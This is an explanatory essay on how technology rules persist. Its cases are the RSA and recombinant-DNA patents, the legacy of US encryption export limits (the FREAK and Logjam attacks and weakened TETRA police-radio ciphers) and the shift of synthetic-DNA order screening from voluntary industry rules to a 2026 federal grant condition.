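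A small example shows how RSA works. The receiver picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, $n = 33$, along with a second number, $e = 3$. To send the message $m = 4$, the sender computes

$$c = m^e \bmod n = 4^3 \bmod 33 = 31,$$

where "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33. The receiver has a private number, $d = 7$, chosen so that $e \times d = 21$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $(3-1)(11-1) = 20$. It recovers the message:

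$$31^7 \bmod 33 = 4.$$

An eavesdropper who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can also find $d$, so real users choose primes large enough to make factoring impractical. The method is short enough that any competent programmer can implement it from a published description. *Scientific American* described it in August 1977, and 7,000 people wrote to MIT for the technical report, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014).

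Public-key cryptography threatened the government's ability to eavesdrop. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's own, feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not read, or would learn that their existing ones were weak. According to its internal history, which Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, the agency considered Diffie and Hellman's technique classified, even though they had discovered it without secret material. The NSA had also reviewed the proposal for the grant that helped fund RSA, but missed the danger because Rivest's wording was so general.

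In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers. He warned that publishing or presenting such work might break the laws on exporting weapons, which covered encryption equipment and technical information about it. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied trying to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

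Hellman was due to present new work with two of his students at a symposium that October. Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and promised the university would defend him, but warned that he could still go to prison if convicted. The lawyer advised against letting the students speak, because Stanford might find it harder to justify paying their legal costs. The students stood on the stage while Hellman presented their papers, and the government did nothing. In May 1978 the Justice Department concluded in an internal memo that it was unconstitutional to use the export rules to stop private researchers from publishing cryptographic ideas. The memo wasn't binding, but it weakened the NSA's position.

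Applying for a patent carried a different risk, because a 1951 law allowed the Patent Office to order an applicant to keep an invention secret. It sent such an order to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, who faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed his encryption device. Three engineers in Seattle who had designed a cheap voice scrambler got a similar order. Officials lifted both orders in 1978 after protests. An order against RSA would have been fairly pointless, because thousands of people had already asked for the details. The inventors lost their foreign patent rights by publishing first, but publication made it much harder for the government to suppress the method.

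### Voluntary review and how it faded

Inman first tried to get a law restricting cryptographic research, but Congress was not interested. He then asked for talks with universities, and in 1980 the American Council on Education set up a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. According to Wallerstein, the group proposed that authors send the NSA a paper when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would promptly suggest any changes, deletions or delays, and explain them as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, three chosen by the president's science adviser and two by the NSA's director, but authors and journals could ignore the result.

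Davida, the only member of the group to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. The NSA worried that researchers might publish a major breakthrough before it could react.

Accounts conflict on what happened next. Pierce argued in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (1984) that the scheme had already failed because researchers ignored it. Corrigan-Gibbs reports Inman's recollection that it ran for about a decade and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) says that the scheme was still in effect and that the NSA had requested only a few changes.

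Pierce probably overstated the lack of cooperation. By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers, in a field that produced fewer than 100 a year. It found security problems in only two, and settled both to everyone's satisfaction. Inman and the National Research Council may both be right in a sense, because a voluntary scheme can formally remain in place long after most people have stopped using it. The study group had recommended a two-year experiment, but nobody seems to have formally ended it. Sending papers to one agency was practical for a few dozen researchers who mostly knew one another, but much less so once companies everywhere needed encryption.

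### One company in charge of RSA

MIT applied for a patent on RSA in December 1977 and received it on 20 September 1983. It granted an exclusive licence to RSA Data Security, a company the three inventors had founded. An exclusive licence gives one company the sole right to use a patent, but that company may be able to license others in turn, as RSA Data Security did. The *History for IPR disclosure* kept by the IETF, which sets internet standards, includes a statement from the company offering licences on "reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms" if a proposed standard required its patent.

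MIT had a defensible commercial reason to license RSA to a single company. Stanford had little need to persuade anyone that recombinant DNA was useful, because firms were already competing to make insulin with it. There was far less demand for RSA. Inman recalled that hardly anyone except governments and drug dealers bought encryption in the 1970s, and that even later the supply of good systems exceeded the demand. A company has more reason to work for years to create a market if it expects to keep most of the profit. Under a non-exclusive licence, competitors that had spent nothing could have shared that profit.

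But RSA Data Security also sold encryption software, so anyone who wrote their own version of RSA was a potential competitor. Stanford sold no drugs, and it earned more when more companies used its method.

| | Recombinant DNA | RSA |
|---|---|---|
| Application and grant | November 1974, December 1980 | December 1977, September 1983 |
| Who set the terms | Stanford, which sold no products | RSA Data Security, which sold encryption software |
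| Who could license the method | Any company, directly from Stanford | Companies that reached terms with RSA Data Security or its partners |
| Expiry | 2 December 1997 | 20 September 2000 |

The effect was worst for free software, because a programmer who gives a program away has no price to add a royalty to and cannot count the copies. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, without a licence for the RSA algorithm. RSA Data Security objected, and the dispute lasted until 1994, when MIT began distributing a version that used the company's own code and was free only for non-commercial users. The company also filed and threatened lawsuits, which discouraged people from writing encryption software at all.

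For a time the patent was hard to avoid, because from 1990 RSA Data Security belonged to a partnership that controlled both the MIT patent and Stanford's patents on Diffie and Hellman's work. *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, Bruce Schneier's 1996 handbook, describes how one partner sued RSA Data Security in 1994, claiming that the RSA patent was invalid, and left users unsure whose licence they would need. Schneier told readers to note the date of 29 April 1997, when the Diffie-Hellman patent would expire and a related method called ElGamal would be free of it. GNU Privacy Guard, a free alternative to PGP released in 1999, used ElGamal instead of RSA.

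Exclusive control explains only part of the difference between the two markets. Drug development is so expensive that Stanford's fee of $10,000 a year hardly matters, but software can cost almost nothing to copy, and even Stanford's terms would have been unworkable for someone giving a program away. The exemption for non-profit research was probably a more important difference than the number of licensees. If MIT had insisted on a similar exemption for free software from the start, RSA Data Security could still have charged banks and software companies.

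### How much the safety debates mattered

The debate over recombinant DNA had little effect on when Stanford applied for its patent, because the one-year deadline determined the timing, but it had more effect on what the university did afterwards. Stanford had to promise that the inventors would not profit personally and present the patent as a way to enforce the NIH guidelines. It also took the unusual step of opening its patent file to the public while the application was still pending. A university under less suspicion might have done less to reassure people. The criticism may also have encouraged Stanford to offer cheap licences to everyone, but the university had a good commercial reason to do that anyway.

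Safety concerns also affected who owned the invention. Mertz had the idea and much of the technique for copying foreign genes in bacteria, but gave up her experiment because other scientists thought it was dangerous. Cohen and Boyer used different DNA and became the inventors on the patent. The experiments weren't identical, and Mertz might not have wanted a patent. Still, a scientist who saw what happened to her could reasonably conclude that researchers who hold back for safety lose credit and get no compensation for it.

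The rules also affected competition over products. Genentech built its insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human DNA, so the strictest precautions didn't apply to it. The safety debate therefore influenced which method Genentech chose and how fast its rivals could work, but there is much less evidence that it determined how Stanford licensed the basic technique.

In cryptography, the dispute over publication was mostly separate from the business. The voluntary review covered research papers, while RSA Data Security sold software, which faced separate, stricter export limits. Meyer's letter and the secrecy orders could have changed the business greatly by keeping the RSA method out of print or blocking its patent, but they failed, partly because the method had spread so quickly.

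The patent didn't help the NSA much either. It may have slowed the adoption of encryption in the United States, but it had no force abroad, because the inventors had published before applying. Foreign governments, whose messages the agency most wanted to read, could use RSA without paying anyone.

### What the fixed dates did

Everyone knew years in advance when each patent would expire, and neither owner could renew it. That made expiry easier to plan for than a rule that lasts until somebody decides to review it. By 2000 the company, now called RSA Security, no longer relied on the patent for revenue, according to a security analyst quoted in VNU Net's *RSA releases encryption code*. He still expected expiry to bring more competition and give small developers an opportunity.

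RSA Security (2000) gave up very little when it announced on 6 September 2000 that it would stop enforcing the patent, which had two weeks left to run. According to HPCwire's *News Briefs* (2000), its chief executive, Art Coviello, said the approaching expiry date was attracting too much attention and confusing customers. He also said the company had never considered trying to extend the patent, and asked why it would not want RSA to be "the de facto standard in the public domain".

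RSA Security could be relaxed about losing its patent because it had had 17 years to build a brand and sell its products. When the patent expired, the company lost legal control of its method but kept its customers and staff, and much of the internet already used the method. Stanford had no products to fall back on and could not prevent its patent from expiring. From December 1997, companies could use the basic method of recombinant DNA without a licence.

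These expiry dates worked like a sunset clause, but they were unrelated to the state of either technology. Each patent lasted 17 years from the date it was granted, so both expired about 23 years after the first application. For RSA, that period included the 1990s, when businesses and the public were moving onto the internet and free encryption software would have been especially useful.

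## Installed software: export limits on encryption

The American government lifted most of its limits on exporting encryption in 2000, but companies had spent the 1990s building those limits into their products, and they stayed in the software after the rule was repealed. Fifteen years later, researchers found that an attacker could use the weak encryption left in these programs to read supposedly secure web traffic. By contrast, nobody had to rewrite any software when the RSA patent expired, also in 2000.

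A policy can survive in software because programs have to agree on how to communicate. If a government lets companies sell only weakened encryption abroad, the companies build a weak mode for the exported products. They also have to include it in the strong products they sell at home, or the two versions could not connect. The weak mode therefore ends up even in copies that never leave the country. When the government drops the rule, the weak mode stays in every copy until somebody removes it.

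An attacker who knows an encryption method can try every possible key, so longer keys are safer. A key of 40 bits, or binary digits, has $2^{40}$ possible values, which is about 1.1 trillion. A computer that tests a million keys a second would try them all in about 13 days. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so a 56-bit key would take the same computer 65,536 times as long, or about 2,300 years. All the world's computers together could not come close to trying every 128-bit key.

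### Strong at home, weak abroad

In 1992 the State Department and the Software Publishers Association, an industry group, agreed that companies could export programs containing RSA Data Security's RC2 and RC4 ciphers with keys of 40 bits or less. Netscape, which made an early web browser, had to release one version with 128-bit keys and another with 40-bit keys for export.

The export limits did not work well for long. According to *Encryption and U.S. Law*, a chapter of an O'Reilly computing handbook, two independent groups broke 40-bit keys from the export browser in mid-1995, using many machines for several days. Foreigners could also get strong encryption without much trouble. According to a book from the technical publisher Packt, people copied the 128-bit browser to European servers, and others wrote software to switch on the strong encryption already present in the export version.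 The Debian project, which makes a free operating system, kept its cryptographic software on download sites outside the United States.

The limits also entered the standards for web encryption. Browsers and websites set up secure connections using a standard called TLS, or its predecessor SSL. The browser sends a list of the encryption methods it can use, and the website's server picks one. To comply with the export rules, SSL 3 and TLS 1.0 included several deliberately weak methods, known as export-grade encryption. One used RC4 with a 40-bit key. Others limited keys to 512 bits for RSA and for Diffie-Hellman, a method by which two computers agree on a secret key over an open line. (RSA and Diffie-Hellman need much longer keys than RC4 because an attacker can use mathematical shortcuts, such as factoring, instead of trying every key.) According to *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan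 and colleagues, 2019), only the NSA was supposed to be able to break the 512-bit Diffie-Hellman keys.

In January 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export any encryption product to individuals, businesses and other non-government users. The final version, published that October, also dropped a 30-day wait and the distinction between government and private customers for exports to the European Union and eight other countries. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) wrote that the January rules followed a "protracted tug of war" between the computer industry and the government, and that the industry regarded them as a victory.

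The next version of the web standard, TLS 1.1, prohibited the export methods, and the main browsers eventually stopped offering them. But the encryption libraries that browsers and servers relied on still contained the code for these methods, and many servers still accepted requests to use them.

### FREAK and Logjam

In 2015, two overlapping teams of researchers found ways to make a modern browser use this old encryption. In both attacks, called FREAK and Logjam, the attacker must control part of the network between the browser and the website, such as a Wi-Fi hotspot.

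In FREAK, the browser asks for ordinary RSA, and the attacker changes the request in transit to ask for the export version. A server that still accepts that version sends back a 512-bit key. The browser should reject this key because it never asked for one, but *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) found that many programs accepted it. When a program does, the attacker can factor the key and then read or change whatever the browser and the website send each other. The flaw affected most mobile browsers and most desktop browsers.

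Internet-wide scans suggested that more than 25% of HTTPS servers, which provide encrypted web pages, still accepted export-grade RSA, which Beurdouche and colleagues called "a surprisingly high number". One of their collaborators, Nadia Heninger, factored the keys of prominent websites within hours on computers rented from Amazon. An attacker would not have to repeat this for every visitor, because many servers reused the same weak key for days. Researchers had first factored a number of this size in 1999, before the government relaxed its rules.

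Logjam works in a similar way against Diffie-Hellman, but it does not depend on a browser bug. A server signs part of its reply to prove its identity. The signed part does not include which method the server has chosen, and an export-grade reply has the same format as an ordinary one, so even a browser that follows the standard correctly can accept an export-grade reply as an ordinary one.

Adrian and colleagues scanned the million most popular websites in March 2015 and found that 539,000 offered HTTPS. About 45,000 of these (8.4%) accepted export-grade Diffie-Hellman. Breaking it takes one long calculation for each prime number that servers use, then a short calculation for each connection. The long calculation took the team a week, and the short one typically took 70 seconds.

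A week's work by a cluster of computers is a lot to spend on one website. But 82% of the vulnerable sites used the same prime, because it came in the code of many versions of Apache, a popular web server program. The long calculation used about 89,000 core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core running for an hour). If an attacker spread that over all the sites sharing the prime, the cost per site would be

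$$\frac{89{,}000}{0.82 \times 45{,}100} \approx 2.4 \text{ core-hours}.$$

Had each site chosen its own prime, the attacker would have needed the full 89,000 core-hours for every one of them.

### Why nobody took the options out

Server operators kept the export options for compatibility, which was a sensible reason in 2000. Many people abroad still had export browsers, and an online shop that refused weak connections would have turned them away. Because their browsers worked on most sites, these users had little reason to upgrade.

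The reason for supporting export encryption faded gradually, so there was never an obvious day to remove it. Suppose one visitor in 10,000 still has an export browser. A site with a million visitors would shut out 100 people by removing the weak option, and some of them would complain, whereas nobody would complain if the site kept it. *A messy state of the union*, a later version of the FREAK paper, explains that, in general, software that is too strict may fail to connect with other programs, while software that is too liberal may be insecure. An administrator finds out about failed connections almost immediately but may never find out that the software is insecure.

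Nobody was responsible for removing the options, either. The Commerce Department regulated exports and had no reason to follow what happened to the code afterwards. The designers of TLS could drop the weak methods from a new version but could not alter copies of the old one. Many server administrators probably never looked at the list of methods their software accepted. Browser makers had stopped offering export encryption and could reasonably think they had dealt with it. Programmers also copied the old code into new projects. BoringSSL and LibreSSL, which began as offshoots of the widely used library OpenSSL, inherited the flaw behind FREAK, although their developers fixed it before the researchers reported it.

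Finally, the options caused no visible problems. A modern browser and server would normally agree on something stronger, so the weak code went unused. The unchanged code became more dangerous over the years because computers and factoring methods improved. Between 2015 and 2017 alone, better software and hardware cut the week-long calculation behind Logjam to about two days. Adrian and colleagues call the leftover complexity "technical debt", a programmers' term for shortcuts that cause extra work later. Here the risk fell mostly on the websites' visitors, who had no easy way to see which methods a server accepted.

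### Secret algorithms in police radios

Anyone could read about the weak web options in the published standard. TETRA, a European radio standard from 1995, contained an export compromise that its users could not see. Police forces, armies, railways and power companies in more than 100 countries use TETRA. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) developed TETRA's encryption algorithms, TEA1 to TEA4, and for more than 25 years showed them only to radio manufacturers and others who signed a non-disclosure agreement.

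*All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels, 2023) reported five vulnerabilities in the TETRA radio standard. The three researchers, from the Dutch security consultancy Midnight Blue, recovered the encryption algorithms TEA1, TEA2 and TEA3 from Motorola's radio software and made them public. TEA1, which mainly protects commercial users such as pipeline and railway operators, takes an 80-bit key but reduces it internally to 32 bits. That leaves 4.3 billion possible keys, and a computer testing a million a second would try them all in 72 minutes.

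Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs ETSI's TETRA committee, confirmed that the reduction was deliberate. He told the journalist Kim Zetter that if the key "had 80 bits of entropy, it wouldn't be exportable" (Zetter, in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*). He also thought 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. That is doubtful, because the Netscape keys that outsiders broke in 1995 took 256 times as much work to break, and Midnight Blue ran its TEA1 attack successfully on a consumer laptop from 1998.

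ETSI objected to the word "backdoor" and said that export rules determine how strong the encryption can be, according to Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released*. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier replied in *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios* (2023) that ETSI had just given the definition of a backdoor. Either way, export law does not explain why ETSI advertised an 80-bit key, since a plain 32-bit key would have satisfied the rules just as well, as Alich, Askeland and colleagues point out in *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1*. An ETSI spokeswoman said manufacturers knew about the reduced key strength and could have advised their customers. But the non-disclosure agreements kept customers from finding out, while hostile governments probably had the specification anyway, as Meijer and colleagues argue. They also suspect that the secrecy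 discouraged researchers from studying TETRA at all, since one of the worst flaws was in the part of the standard that ETSI had published.

ETSI kept the algorithms secret on what Murgatroyd called a "strong recommendation" from governments. He told Zetter that ETSI could publish them on its own authority, but when she asked why it didn't, he answered, "I don't know." His answer is unusually direct evidence of entrenchment, although the governments may have had reasons for their recommendation.

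ETSI had already revised the standard in October 2022 to fix flaws the researchers had reported to it privately. It had also introduced three new algorithms, TEA5 to TEA7, and meant to keep those secret too. According to Zetter's *European Standards Body Votes to Release Secret Algorithms*, researchers, customers and some of ETSI's own members criticised this, and about 30 member organisations considered the question. They agreed unanimously in October 2023 to publish all seven algorithms. ETSI (2023) explained that secrecy had been common practice in the early 1990s, and accepted that public scrutiny can uncover flaws before a system goes into wide use.

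ETSI ended the secrecy in 2024 by publishing the algorithms, but it was still weakening encryption. Alich and colleagues explain that TEA7, the successor to TEA1, takes a 192-bit key but is only as strong as a cipher with a 56-bit key. This is hard to reconcile with ETSI's 2022 statement that the new algorithms would withstand brute-force attacks beyond 2040. The choice of 56 bits may come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which exporting countries coordinate their controls on weapons and dual-use goods. Its members agreed in December 1998 to free 56-bit encryption from control, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000). If so, TEA7 is weak more because of a rule that still applies than because of inertia. Murgatroyd told Zetter that officials had stopped some European companies from selling the stronger TEA3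 abroad, so the companies had to supply TEA1 instead.

Midnight Blue found more problems in August 2025. In 2023, ETSI had advised users who needed better protection to add end-to-end encryption, a second layer that protects messages all the way from one radio to the other. But one option for that layer reduces a 128-bit key to 56 bits, according to The Hacker News' *Radio Encryption Flaws* (2025). heise online's *Digital public authority radio* reported that the reason was apparently export control again, and that it was unclear whether customers knew about the reduction. The end-to-end scheme came from an industry association, TCCA, and probably only some of the scheme's users have the reduced key, according to Zetter's WIRED article *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked*. Users who followed ETSI's advice in order to avoid encryption weakened by export controls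 could still have bought a version with the same kind of weakness. The researchers also found that the fix for one of the 2023 flaws was inadequate.

### Path dependence or careless maintenance?

Carelessness alone might explain FREAK and Logjam, without path dependence. Programmers often leave old code in place, and administrators often ignore settings that seem to work. Beurdouche and colleagues tested eight TLS libraries and found serious flaws in six. Many of those flaws had nothing to do with export rules, and PolarSSL, which was written from scratch, had none of them. Servers for virtual private networks, which companies use to connect remote staff, had a similar problem. In 2015 about two-thirds of them preferred a 1,024-bit Diffie-Hellman prime that came from a 1998 standard and was not an export-grade option.

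The four tests for path dependence help show how much carelessness explains. Another choice was certainly available. The web standard could have put the export methods in a separate add-on, which would have been easier to withdraw, and from 2000 anyone could have removed them.

In the 1990s, each export browser gave websites a reason to accept weak connections, and each website that did so made export browsers more useful. This process reversed after 2000 as people replaced their browsers. By 2015, only about one in eight popular HTTPS sites that used Diffie-Hellman still accepted the export version.

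The objection is weakest on the test of whether costs or intentions would have led to the same result without the export rules. Carelessness can explain why programmers left the 512-bit cap in their software, but without those rules there was little reason to write it into the standard. FREAK needed both the export option and a programming error, while Logjam worked even on browsers that followed the standard. Neglect alone would still have left old settings on many servers, as the 1,024-bit prime shows, but those took far more computation to attack. Adrian and colleagues estimated that the long calculation for one 1,024-bit prime would take roughly 6 million core-years, against about 10 for the 512-bit prime they broke. Their estimate could be off by a factor of ten, but the gap would still be between a calculation a government might manage and one a university did in a week.

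The reversal test supports the sceptic's view. OpenSSL, Apple and Microsoft all issued fixes after the researchers reported FREAK. After Logjam, the main browsers began to reject short primes, and Google's Chrome dropped this form of Diffie-Hellman. By then the change took little effort from any single company, so the web was not locked in to export-grade encryption. Path dependence explains how the weak options spread and why servers kept them while export browsers were common, but neglect better explains why they remained in later years.

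Lock-in is more plausible for TETRA, because a radio and its base station have to use the same algorithm. ETSI could end the secrecy with one meeting, but a railway that relies on TEA1 has to update or replace its radios and base stations before it can use anything stronger. The railway cannot switch to TEA2, because only public-safety authorities in Europe may use it.

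## Voluntary industry rules: DNA order screening and the release of biological AI models

The limits on exporting encryption began as government policy and ended up in companies' products, but the rules for selling synthetic DNA began with companies. They wrote the rules in 2009, when the market for whole genes was small and no law required sellers to check orders. In November 2026, the American government made a stricter version of these checks a condition of its research grants.

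DNA companies make DNA from chemicals and don't need a living thing to copy. A customer sends a sequence of bases, the four chemical units that encode genetic information, and receives the DNA by post. Short strands are called oligonucleotides, or oligos, while a gene is usually hundreds or thousands of bases long. Vaccine and drug researchers routinely order both. In 2002, scientists at Stony Brook, New York, used synthetic DNA to make a working poliovirus without starting from a live one. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, called the study a warning about terrorism, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

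### How a company checks an order

A company that screens its orders looks at both the DNA and the buyer, as Gammack explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. He runs Ansa Biotechnologies, which makes synthetic DNA. The usual steps are:

1. Software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. It also works out which proteins the DNA would produce and compares those.
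2. The company confirms who the customer is and checks the name against government lists of people it may not supply.
3. If the DNA matches something dangerous, an expert examines the match, and the company asks what the customer wants it for. The company then fills the order, asks for more evidence or refuses. American guidance tells companies that still have doubts to contact the FBI.

Much of the argument over these rules concerns the threshold, which is the shortest dangerous stretch of DNA that the software must recognise. A lower threshold catches more but also raises more false alarms, because a dangerous organism shares many short stretches of DNA with harmless relatives. Experts have to review each alarm, which is expensive. Suppose one order in 50 raises an alarm and an expert spends an hour on it, at $100 an hour. Screening then costs an average of $2 an order, which is 0.4% of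 the price of a $500 order but 4% of a $50 one. When the government asked for comments in 2020, respondents said that screening was taking up a growing share of costs because the price of DNA kept falling while the cost of experts did not.

### Two standards in 2009

Some companies were screening DNA orders by the early 2000s. Blue Heron Biotech, near Seattle, agreed to test screening software after the anthrax attacks of 2001. The industry became more worried in 2004, when Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law's definition arguably also covered the harmless virus in the smallpox vaccine, and companies feared that an ordinary order could make them accomplices. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter bought a small piece of smallpox DNA, altered to be harmless, and had it delivered to a house in London.

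That summer seven companies formed a consortium to agree on common checks and to lobby for sensible regulation before anything went wrong. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually stopped operating, but the companies were still interested in writing their own rules.

By 2009 gene synthesis companies had two screening standards to choose from. A group of German companies had drafted a code under which a human expert would review any worrying match. GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, proposed a faster and cheaper standard, in which a computer would compare each order with a fixed list, without human review. Critics said many companies were already doing better than that, and by September GeneArt and DNA2.0 had withdrawn the plan. In November both joined Blue Heron and two other companies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC). Under its protocol,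 members had to use expert review and keep their screening records for eight years.

The later rules were probably easiest to change at this point. If two of the largest sellers had adopted the cheaper method, competitors would have been under pressure to do the same, and the government would have had a weaker practice to copy.

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published draft guidance eight days after the IGSC announced its protocol. The consortium said the two were largely consistent. It has since described its protocol as a response to the guidance, although the protocol came first. An official working group had been preparing the guidance since 2007, so the companies and the government were probably influencing each other throughout.

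In December 2006 an official advisory board recommended mandatory common standards and suggested that federally funded scientists be required to buy from companies that met them. The working group preferred voluntary guidance because officials could update it more easily than a law and would not need to set up a regulator. The government took almost 20 years to return to the board's suggestion in a form it could enforce.

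### From 200 bases to 50

HHS issued the final guidance in October 2010. It asked companies to screen all orders for double-stranded DNA, but their software only had to recognise dangerous stretches of at least 200 bases. Some commenters had called this threshold arbitrary, and HHS agreed. The guidance left out oligos, which were harder to screen and to turn into anything dangerous. Some people in the industry thought the guidance set a lower standard than companies had already adopted.

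HHS promised to review the guidance regularly, but it made no serious attempt until 2018. It abandoned that attempt, started again in 2020, and lowered the threshold to 50 bases in October 2023. The old threshold, which its own authors considered arbitrary, had lasted 13 years. Industry resistance does not explain the delay very well, since most of the 2020 comments on the subject supported a threshold of 40 to 50 bases. More likely, HHS left the rule alone because it was voluntary and caused no visible trouble.

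The 2023 guidance was still voluntary, but an executive order on AI that President Biden signed the same month changed that. Under the framework that followed in 2024, scientists with federal funding could buy synthetic DNA only from companies that declared they were screening properly. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes two planned screening thresholds, 200 bases from 26 April 2025 and 50 bases from 13 October 2026.

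President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. On 5 May, nine days after the first stage was due to begin, he signed an order that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they took 18 months. Epstein and colleagues found that, in the meantime, researchers were unsure whether the 2023 guidance still applied to them. IGSC members still had clear commitments to one another, because the group had updated its protocol in September 2024.

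The White House published the replacement on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. Its enforcement is much stronger than before, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software and maintain the list of dangerous sequences. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

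| American rule | Whom it covers | Threshold in bases | How long to keep records | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 guidance | Companies, voluntarily | 200 | 8 years | Nobody |
| 2023 guidance | Companies and users, voluntarily | 50 | 3 years, or 8 if possible | Nobody |
| 2024 framework | Buyers with federal research money | 200, then 50 | 3 years | Companies vouch for themselves |
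| 2026 policy | Buyers with federal research money | 50 | 8 years | NIST |

The 2026 policy leaves out privately funded laboratories, which do about a quarter of American research on human pathogens. Congress is considering two bills that would cover every seller. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Senate bill in January 2026, and the House version went to committee on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

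Britain published guidance on screening DNA orders in October 2024. It closely resembles the American guidance of 2023 and is also voluntary. The European Commission proposed a law in December 2025 that would require every company selling synthetic DNA in the EU to screen its orders, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027.

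### Why companies asked for a law

Screening DNA orders delays them and sometimes means turning customers away. Gammack complains that a company that skips screening "may win the order". But a disaster would hurt every company, including those that screen.

Suppose 20 companies sell DNA, and an attack using synthetic DNA would cost each of them $50 million in lost business, no matter which company supplied the DNA. Each company that screens its orders lowers the chance of an attack in any year by 0.1 percentage points, which saves every company an expected $50,000 a year, or $1 million across all 20. If screening costs each company $400,000 a year, none gains by screening alone, but all gain if everyone screens. A company that stops while the other 19 continue saves $400,000 a year and loses only $50,000, and it can use the savings to undercut the others on price.

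These figures are invented, and many companies screened without a law. They cared about their reputations and legal liability, and some hoped to prevent stricter regulation. But the example shows why a company might sincerely want the government to require it to do something it could do voluntarily.

A mandate would also favor large companies over small ones. A fixed cost of $400,000 is 0.4% of sales for a company that sells $100 million of DNA a year, but 8% for one that sells $5 million. Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could entrench the biggest sellers for this reason. They suggest public standards and a competitive market in outside screening services, so that small companies wouldn't have to build their own systems. Free screening software already exists, but someone still has to pay experts to review the orders it flags.

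The campaign for a law widened in June 2026 with an open letter to Congress, which GEN published as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories included leaders of American DNA companies and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, according to the Foundation for American Innovation (2026), one of the organisers. The letter argued that AI could remove the gaps in knowledge that have kept most people from making biological weapons, though it called the evidence on present dangers "genuinely mixed".

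AI companies have another reason to support screening, whether or not it influenced them. The law would make DNA companies pay for it, and reliable checks on DNA orders would weaken the case for restricting what AI models can do in biology.

People disagree about whether the danger justifies a mandate. Epstein and colleagues describe a school of thought that considers screening requirements largely performative, because publicly funded laboratories already work under safety oversight. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, welcomed the voluntary guidance in 2010 and argued against anything stricter, but by 2021 she was testifying for a Maryland bill that would have required DNA companies to get a state certificate. The state's technology industry council opposed the bill, arguing in part that regulation should be federal, and the sponsors withdrew it.

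### How well the checks work

Companies that follow the same protocol can still screen very differently. Kane and Parker interviewed 18 of them and reported in 2024 that the companies differed in how sensitive their software was and how they checked their own performance. Kane and Parker blamed the lack of standard oversight.

In one of the two tests that have drawn the most attention, researchers connected with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 companies had filled test orders that, in the researchers' view, should have caused concern. The IGSC called the study misleading, saying its members knew that the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories and had screened both the DNA and the customer correctly. This objection is reasonable, since the customer check is meant to let real scientists through. But it also shows that screening depends heavily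 on that check, which Gammack says can come down to subjective judgment.

The other test, in 2025, was more encouraging. A team led by Microsoft found that some screening software missed potentially dangerous proteins designed with AI. The software's developers then improved it, and in a second round it missed about 3% of them, as Franz reports in *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* (2026). Because the developers knew what they were fixing, the second result is weaker evidence of how the software would handle a new kind of design.

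Coverage is the larger gap. Franz says that IGSC members have most of the world's commercial capacity for making synthetic DNA. But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that an outsider can identify. Both can be true if a few large companies make most of the DNA. For safety, the number of sellers who don't screen may matter more than their share of sales, because a determined buyer needs to find only one that doesn't screen.

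### What lasted from the voluntary rules

The 2026 policy still follows the outline of the 2009 protocol, in which companies check the sequence and the customer, keep records, and refuse or report an order when doubts remain. Some details also came from industry. The consortium's 2017 protocol limited sales of regulated sequences to *bona fide* institutions, and HHS used the same term in 2023. A 2022 California law directed state universities to consider the consortium's criteria when buying DNA. The eight-year record-keeping period is weaker evidence of copying, because HHS took it from the time limit for prosecuting a related crime, and the companies may have done the same.

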